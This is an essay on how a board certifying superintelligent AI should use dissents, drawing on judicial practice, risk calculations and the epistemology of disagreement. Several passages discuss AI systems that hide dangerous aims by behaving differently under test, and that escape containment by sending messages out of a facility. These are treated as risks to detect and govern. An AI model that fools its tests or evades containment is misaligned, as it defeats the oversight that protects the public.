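Ginsburg and Scalia both thought that a forceful dissent improves the majority's opinion. This benefit applies best to certification, because it comes before the developer builds anything. If a board member who doubts the containment circulates a draft dissent before the vote, the majority may require an outside test, narrow the permission or change its mind. Brennan also thought that dissents stop a court's decision-making from becoming rigid or stale. A board would face this danger if it kept approving similar safety cases for similar reasons.

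The majority can answer an objection well only if its members understand the safety case themselves. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands it, because developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write documents that merely look coherent. They want each decision-maker to write a short statement explaining why their understanding is sufficient, what they do not grasp, and whether those gaps matter. They worked through two scenarios, one involving an AI coding agent at a fictional robotics company, but have not yet tested whether such statements reveal what a person understands. If all nine board members wrote one, a member who voted yes with serious doubts would leave a record of them, as a judge does with a *dubitante*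 opinion.

Dissents could also limit how broadly others read the ruling. The board certifies one specified system, but other developers will look for signs of what it would approve next. Suppose the containment dissenter explains that the barriers might hold a system with no outside contact, but not one that advises its operators. The next applicant then knows that a 7–2 approval of the first kind of system gives little support for approving the second. However, governments seem to comply more slowly with split human rights rulings, and a developer might likewise treat a divided board's conditions as negotiable.

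A dissent is useful as a warning to outsiders, such as legislators, insurers and foreign governments, only if they have time to respond. A certifying board should therefore publish its ruling, with any dissents, some weeks before the permission takes effect. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes dissents only after licensing.

Personal accountability carries over less well. Judges are careful with opinions they sign because readers may later embarrass them, but this assumes there will be readers. Tegmark raised a similar problem with lawsuits in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate published by Liron Shapira. When Ball said a company would be liable for the harm its system caused, Tegmark asked whom it would pay if everyone were dead. Ball accepted that liability does not help in that case.

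Kerr's view that judges should say what they think, whether or not it has any effect, applies equally to experts. It matters more here because the *Statement on Superintelligence* also requires strong public buy-in. People cannot meaningfully accept a risk if the board has not told them that two of its nine experts consider it too high.

### When the correction comes too late

The legal system can tolerate some mistakes because later courts can overrule them. Those mistakes still hurt people, and poor defendants who had been imprisoned after trials without a lawyer did not get those years back after *Gideon v. Wainwright*. But in 1963 there was still a Supreme Court to decide the case, whereas a wrong certification of a superintelligent system might leave nobody able to reverse it.

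Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the hardest problems in making AI pursue the goals people intend will probably appear only once systems are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. They add that major advances in AI methods could come with little warning. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Ball is more optimistic and doubts that a new system would cause extinction on "Day One". If he is right, the board would have some time to learn from a mistake, but it would have to decide whether to certify the system without knowing which view was right.

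The board could correct a mistake while the developer was still building the system, much as the nuclear regulator could order changes at Vogtle after licensing it, but it might not be able to once the system was running.

The comparison with courts works better for refusals than for approvals. If the board refuses permission by 7 to 2 and the dissenters think the system is safe enough, the developer can cite their opinion in its next application. The refusal may have delayed large benefits by years, but the board can still reverse its decision. Brandeis's preference for settling the law over settling it correctly would therefore be tolerable advice for a refusal, though bad advice for an approval.

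### What a dissent might be worth later

A simple formula shows how much depends on warning signs. Let *p* be the chance that the majority is wrong. Let *q* be the chance that warning signs appear in time, given that it is wrong, and *r* the chance that the dissent makes the board act on them when it otherwise would not. Then:

later value = *p* × *q* × *r*

With values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the result is 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The majority would be wrong in 100 of 1,000 such rulings. Warning signs would appear in time in 30 of those 100, and in 15 of those 30 the board would act only because of the dissent. In the other 70, the system would be unsafe and nobody would find out in time.

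As *q* falls to zero, so does a dissent's value after the decision, however good the dissent is, leaving only its effects before the decision. If the prospect of a published dissent prevented a fifth of the board's mistakes, it would lower the chance of a mistake by 2 percentage points (0.1 × 0.2), whether or not any warning signs appeared.

The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose the majority is right in 90 per cent of rulings, and misleading signs of danger appear in 10 per cent of those. If the dissent leads the board to act on half of these misleading signs, it will cause needless suspensions in 4.5 per cent of all rulings, three times as often as it corrects a mistake. That is worthwhile only if a needless suspension does far less harm than a missed danger.

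### How sure the majority can be

The seven members in the majority may think that *p* is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why readers should not take such a figure at face value. A calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

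Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and that, if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Their test case is the safety of particle colliders. Some people feared that an American collider, the RHIC, might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, in an argument with about 30 steps. Even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of error overall, far more than the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom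 found a gap. The analysis had treated the survival of the Earth and stars as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a universe in which their planet had survived. Their corrected limit on the risk was lower than the original. An argument can therefore be flawed and its conclusion still right, so the chance of a flaw in the safety case is not the same as *p*.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. A physicist who had studied the collider's safety spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Error rates in published science suggest that the chance of a flaw in the safety assessment could be about one in 100, or even one in ten.

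A dissent can supply terms that the majority left out of its risk estimate. Suppose the majority puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, assuming containment works. The dissenter sees a 5 per cent chance that containment fails and, if it does, a one in ten chance of disaster. On those numbers, the risk is about 0.5 per cent, some 5,000 times the majority's figure. The majority must then explain why it rejects the dissenter's numbers, which it may have good reasons to do.

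### Drafting the two dissents

After the vote, a dissenter can no longer change *p*, but can raise *q* and *r* by writing for people who may need the opinion later. Safety engineers have begun to develop a template for this. They use the term "defeater" for a reason a safety claim might fail. For example, a drone may be able to fly safely in the current wind *unless* there is unexpected turbulence higher up.

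*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and sets out 16 criteria for recording such challenges. A good record states the assumptions behind the challenge, the conditions in which it applies, how serious it is and which events should prompt a review. It also keeps the rebuttals, because a rejected argument can be as informative as an accepted one. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on only two case studies, so it is too early to say whether the cards lead to better decisions.

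Most judicial dissents contain the disputed premise and little else from this list. A safety dissent should also state what evidence would change its author's mind and make a dated prediction. Finally, it should propose a reopening condition, an observable event, named in advance, that obliges the board to reconsider. The board's two dissents might look like this in summary:

| | Concealed aims | Containment |
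|---|---|---|
| Disputed premise | A system that behaves well in tests will behave well in real use | The barriers will hold a system more capable than the people who designed them |
| Author's estimate | 15% chance of dangerous aims that the tests miss | 30% chance of a serious gap in the barriers |
| What would change the author's mind | Outsiders train a dangerous aim into some copies of a smaller system, and testers who do not know which copies find at least 19 in 20 of them | An outside team with the strongest AI it can obtain spends 90 days trying to get a message out of a replica of the facility, and fails |
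| Dated prediction | Within six months of the start of training, testers will find that the system behaves differently when it can tell that it is in a test | The outside team will succeed within the 90 days |
| Reopening condition | An independent laboratory confirms such a difference in any safety test | An unauthorised message leaves the replica or the real facility |

Most of these events would happen before the developer switched on the finished system, which raises *q*. The dissenters can also use the predictions to decide when to give way. Suppose the outside team would get a message out 80 per cent of the time if the barriers had a serious gap, and 10 per cent of the time if they did not. By Bayes' rule, a dissenter who had put the chance of a gap at 30 per cent would raise it to about 77 per cent if the team succeeded and lower it to about 9 per cent if the team failed. The estimate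 would not fall to zero, partly because no outside team would be as capable as the system.

The choice of testers also matters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a test of how well an AI system resisted misuse. In 3,000 hours of work, no tester got the system to produce harmful output in every one of the ten test cases. When the challenge was open to anyone, several people did so within five days. A developer that chose the testers and decided when testing ended could have reported the first result without ever discovering the second.

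A dissent is not binding, so its author cannot impose a reopening condition alone. The board's rules could let any two members register a condition, and require the whole board to vote again if it were met. The majority could still confirm its ruling in that vote. If this raised *r* from 0.5 to 0.8, and early tests raised *q* from 0.3 to 0.5, the later value would grow from 1.5 to 4 percentage points. Smelcer found that later courts are more likely to cite clear dissents, which suggests that plain writing would help too.

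Finke, who studies how an international limit on AI development might end, warns that people would try to manipulate conditions of this kind. Developers would try to satisfy the wording instead of the purpose, and someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could stage incidents. Accuracy also trades off against ease of verification. Members might never agree on whether "the containment looks weak". They could quickly agree that a message had got out, but a capable system might do harm without sending one. A period without incidents involving weaker systems is only limited evidence about stronger ones, so the board should not read much into it.

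### Reading the dissents together

The board's two dissenters object to different but connected premises. In *Modeling and interpreting expert disagreement about artificial superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy found a similar connection in a real dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They split the dispute into three questions: whether humans can evaluate an AI's values, whether humans can create an AI with values they want, and whether an AI could develop such values by itself. In their model, how strongly people should confine an AI depends on the balance between the answers to the first two questions.

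The seven members in the majority might describe their safety case as two layers of protection. If the tests have a 10 per cent chance of missing dangerous aims and the containment has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of both going wrong is 1 per cent only if the two failures are independent. A system clever enough to fool the tests is also more likely to get round the barriers, and if the failures always came together the risk would be 10 per cent. Ord and colleagues point out that, in general, a second argument can greatly reduce the chance of error if it is independent of the first.

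Even if neither dissenter noticed this problem, a reader could identify it by reading both opinions together, but not from the 7 to 2 vote alone.

### Should two dissents block the permission?

The dissents discussed so far did not change the result. In *Law and the Epistemology of Disagreements* (2018), the legal scholar Alex Stein argues that in some cases a dissent should. He starts with two friends who agree to split a restaurant bill and then lose the bill. One has calculated that they owe $26 each, the other $30. They saw the same bill and are about equally good at arithmetic, so each now has a reason to be less confident in their own answer. Stein calls the disagreement second-order evidence, meaning evidence about how far to trust one's own reading of the evidence.

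American appeals judges sometimes decide whether an error at a criminal trial was "harmless beyond a reasonable doubt", and two judges out of three can decide that it was. In *United States v. Garcia-Lagunas* (2016), a detective had told the jury that Hispanic drug traffickers live modestly because they send their money home. Prosecutors conceded this testimony was improper. Two judges upheld the conviction because the other evidence seemed overwhelming, and one dissented. Stein thinks an equally informed colleague's dissent was enough to create a reasonable doubt, so the court should have overturned the conviction.

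The same argument would apply to the board if its standard were near-certainty. For practical reasons, Stein would accept a finding beyond reasonable doubt with one dissenter among eleven judges, but he rejects one with two dissenters out of seven or one out of three. Two out of nine falls between these cases, and he does not say exactly where the line is.

Stein explains why some decisions need more agreement than others. Wrongly upholding a verdict in a contract dispute does about as much harm as wrongly overturning it, but wrongly upholding a long prison sentence is worse than wrongly quashing it. For superintelligence, the difference in harm could be very large. If approving an unsafe system is 99 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the board should approve only if the chance that the system is unsafe is below 1 per cent. Suppose the seven members who favour approval put that chance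 at 0.5 per cent and the two dissenters put it at 20 per cent. The average is about 4.8 per cent, which would rule out approval despite the majority. Stein distrusts simple averaging, because one side of a disagreement may be wrong. He would have decision-makers lower their confidence and then compare the harm each mistake would do.

Agreement on the result can also be weaker than it looks. Stein imagines twelve jurors who all vote to convict, six because they believe only a passer-by and six because they believe only a cashier. He considers this a weaker case than one in which ten jurors believe the passer-by and two believe neither witness. By the same reasoning, the board's seven votes would be weaker evidence if some members trusted only the tests and others trusted only the containment.

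Some philosophers reject Stein's starting point. Thomas Kelly has argued that a belief is justified if the evidence supports it, no matter who disagrees. The dissenter faces disagreement too, so any reduction in confidence applies to both sides and cancels out. Stein's argument is also limited to people with similar knowledge and abilities. If only three board members were specialists in containment and one of them was the dissenter, the vote among them on that question would be 2 to 1. An objection from someone outside the field would count for less.

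The biggest practical objection to a unanimity rule is that it gives each member a veto. Someone who opposed all such systems could block every application, and governments and companies would fight over every seat. Suppose each of the nine members has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe system and a 40 per cent chance of spotting the flaw in an unsafe one. If they judge independently, the results are as follows:

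| Objections needed to block a system | Safe systems blocked | Unsafe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unanimity to approve) | 37% | 99% |
| 2 | 7% | 93% |
| 3 | Under 1% | 77% |
| 5 (simple majority) | Under 0.01% | 27% |

On these numbers, majority rule lets through almost three-quarters of the unsafe systems. Requiring two objections to block a system stops nearly all of them and avoids most of the mistaken refusals that a single veto would cause. But real experts often share training and assumptions, so they would tend to miss the same flaws, and the last column is probably too optimistic for the first few rows.

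Stein accepts that some dissenters only want to obstruct. He would have trial judges ask why a juror is holding out, and count the dissent only if the reasons concern the evidence. The board could similarly require a dissenter to name a disputed premise and a feasible test of it. Two such dissents would suspend the permission until somebody had run the tests. A neutral referee would have to decide whether a test was feasible, since a determined opponent could ask for an impossible one.

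Stein also thinks that, in disputes over what a law factually means, the Supreme Court should be more willing to reconsider a decision when more Justices dissented from it. The board could apply this by granting permission for two years after a 9–0 vote but only six months after a 7–2 vote. When the permission expired, the developer would have to win a majority again, as with Translarna's conditional licence.

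### Would this be a "broad scientific consensus"?

A board of nine is a small sample of a large field. If experts were evenly divided, a randomly chosen board would still vote at least 7 to 2 for approval about 9 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of experts favoured approval, this would happen about 23 per cent of the time. Real members would not be chosen at random, so whoever appointed them could make the field look more united than it was.

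What the dissenters object to matters as much as how many there are. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) draws lessons for a leading AI conference from the UN's climate panel, and points out that consensus does not require researchers to agree on everything. Two dissents about how long a permission should last would be compatible with a broad consensus on safety. But these two dissenters reject premises that the safety case needs. The *Statement on Superintelligence* requires a consensus that development will be both safe and controllable, and the containment dissent directly concerns controllability.

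Scher and colleagues suggest a more demanding test for lifting a halt, which could include an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work and a research field that has solved such problems for years. A board cannot produce either by voting. Finke proposes surveying experts in the United States and China on the main risks and remedies, but expects one today would find many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

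Such disagreement does not mean that a dangerous system is far off, because AI companies can train powerful systems without understanding how they work. In most fields, it would be reassuring. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a nuclear weapon.

A 7–2 certification should therefore not count as a broad consensus by itself, but the dissents could help establish one. If researchers outside the board read the dissents, ran the tests and mostly concluded that the dissenters were wrong, that would be better evidence of consensus than a unanimous ruling by nine people.

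### Names and restricted annexes

An anonymous dissent would keep much of its later value, because the parts that raise *q* and *r* do not need an author's name. An outside team can attack the replica facility without knowing who asked for the test, and the board can vote again without knowing who proposed the reopening condition. Readers could not tell, however, whether the person who doubted the containment was the board's leading specialist or its least experienced member. The board could state the author's field, but on a board of nine this would often identify the author.

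If the board kept the dissents secret, its members could still argue over them before the vote and keep the reopening conditions in a confidential file. But outsiders could not run the tests, recognise a warning sign or ask why the board had not voted again. The value of *r* would depend on the people who had rejected the objection.

Signed dissents are the best choice for this board if members serve a single long term. If terms are renewable, anonymous dissents would be a reasonable second best, since they would still give the public the arguments and the tests.

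Some details should stay secret under any of these rules. A full description of a gap in the containment could help a thief or a hostile government, or reach the system itself through its training data. Other details might be the developer's trade secrets. The board could publish a summary of each dissent and put the sensitive material in a restricted annex. The summary would include everything in the table of the two dissents, and the annex would hold test results, designs and the exact method of attack. A few vetted specialists from outside the board should have access to the annex so they can confirm that it supports the summary.

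The majority or the developer might restrict too much, so the dissenter should write the public summary. An official with no stake in the ruling should decide what to remove, give a reason for each cut and review each cut after a fixed time. Outsiders would still have little to compare the summary with. Barrett and colleagues note that the leading AI developers do not currently give customers safety cases for their models. They also warn that attackers may target the systems used to check safety, which is a reason to guard the annex closely.

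### Dissent as cover

A board could also publish dissents mainly to look open-minded. By the time the board votes, the developer may have spent billions on data centres and governments may be counting on the result. The majority can then praise the dissenters' thoroughness, publish their opinions and change nothing, while the developer assures the public that experts have considered every objection.

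People with power may not weigh a published objection. Ord and colleagues called further analysis of the Large Hadron Collider "critical" because the stakes were so high, but conceded in the same passage that the collider would very probably go ahead without it.

Dissenters, too, can use the procedure to protect their reputations. According to *Judicial Dissent* (2010), German constitutional judges sometimes write separately for personal reasons, such as not wanting certain circles to associate them with a judgment. An expert who expects to lose the vote may find it easier to publish a dissent than to spend weeks trying to persuade colleagues.

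Outsiders could check for both problems by looking at what the objections changed. With each ruling, the board could list the conditions, tests and delays the dissenters obtained, and the objections the majority rejected, with its reasons. If ten split rulings in a row contained no concessions, the dissents would probably be improving the board's image more than safety.
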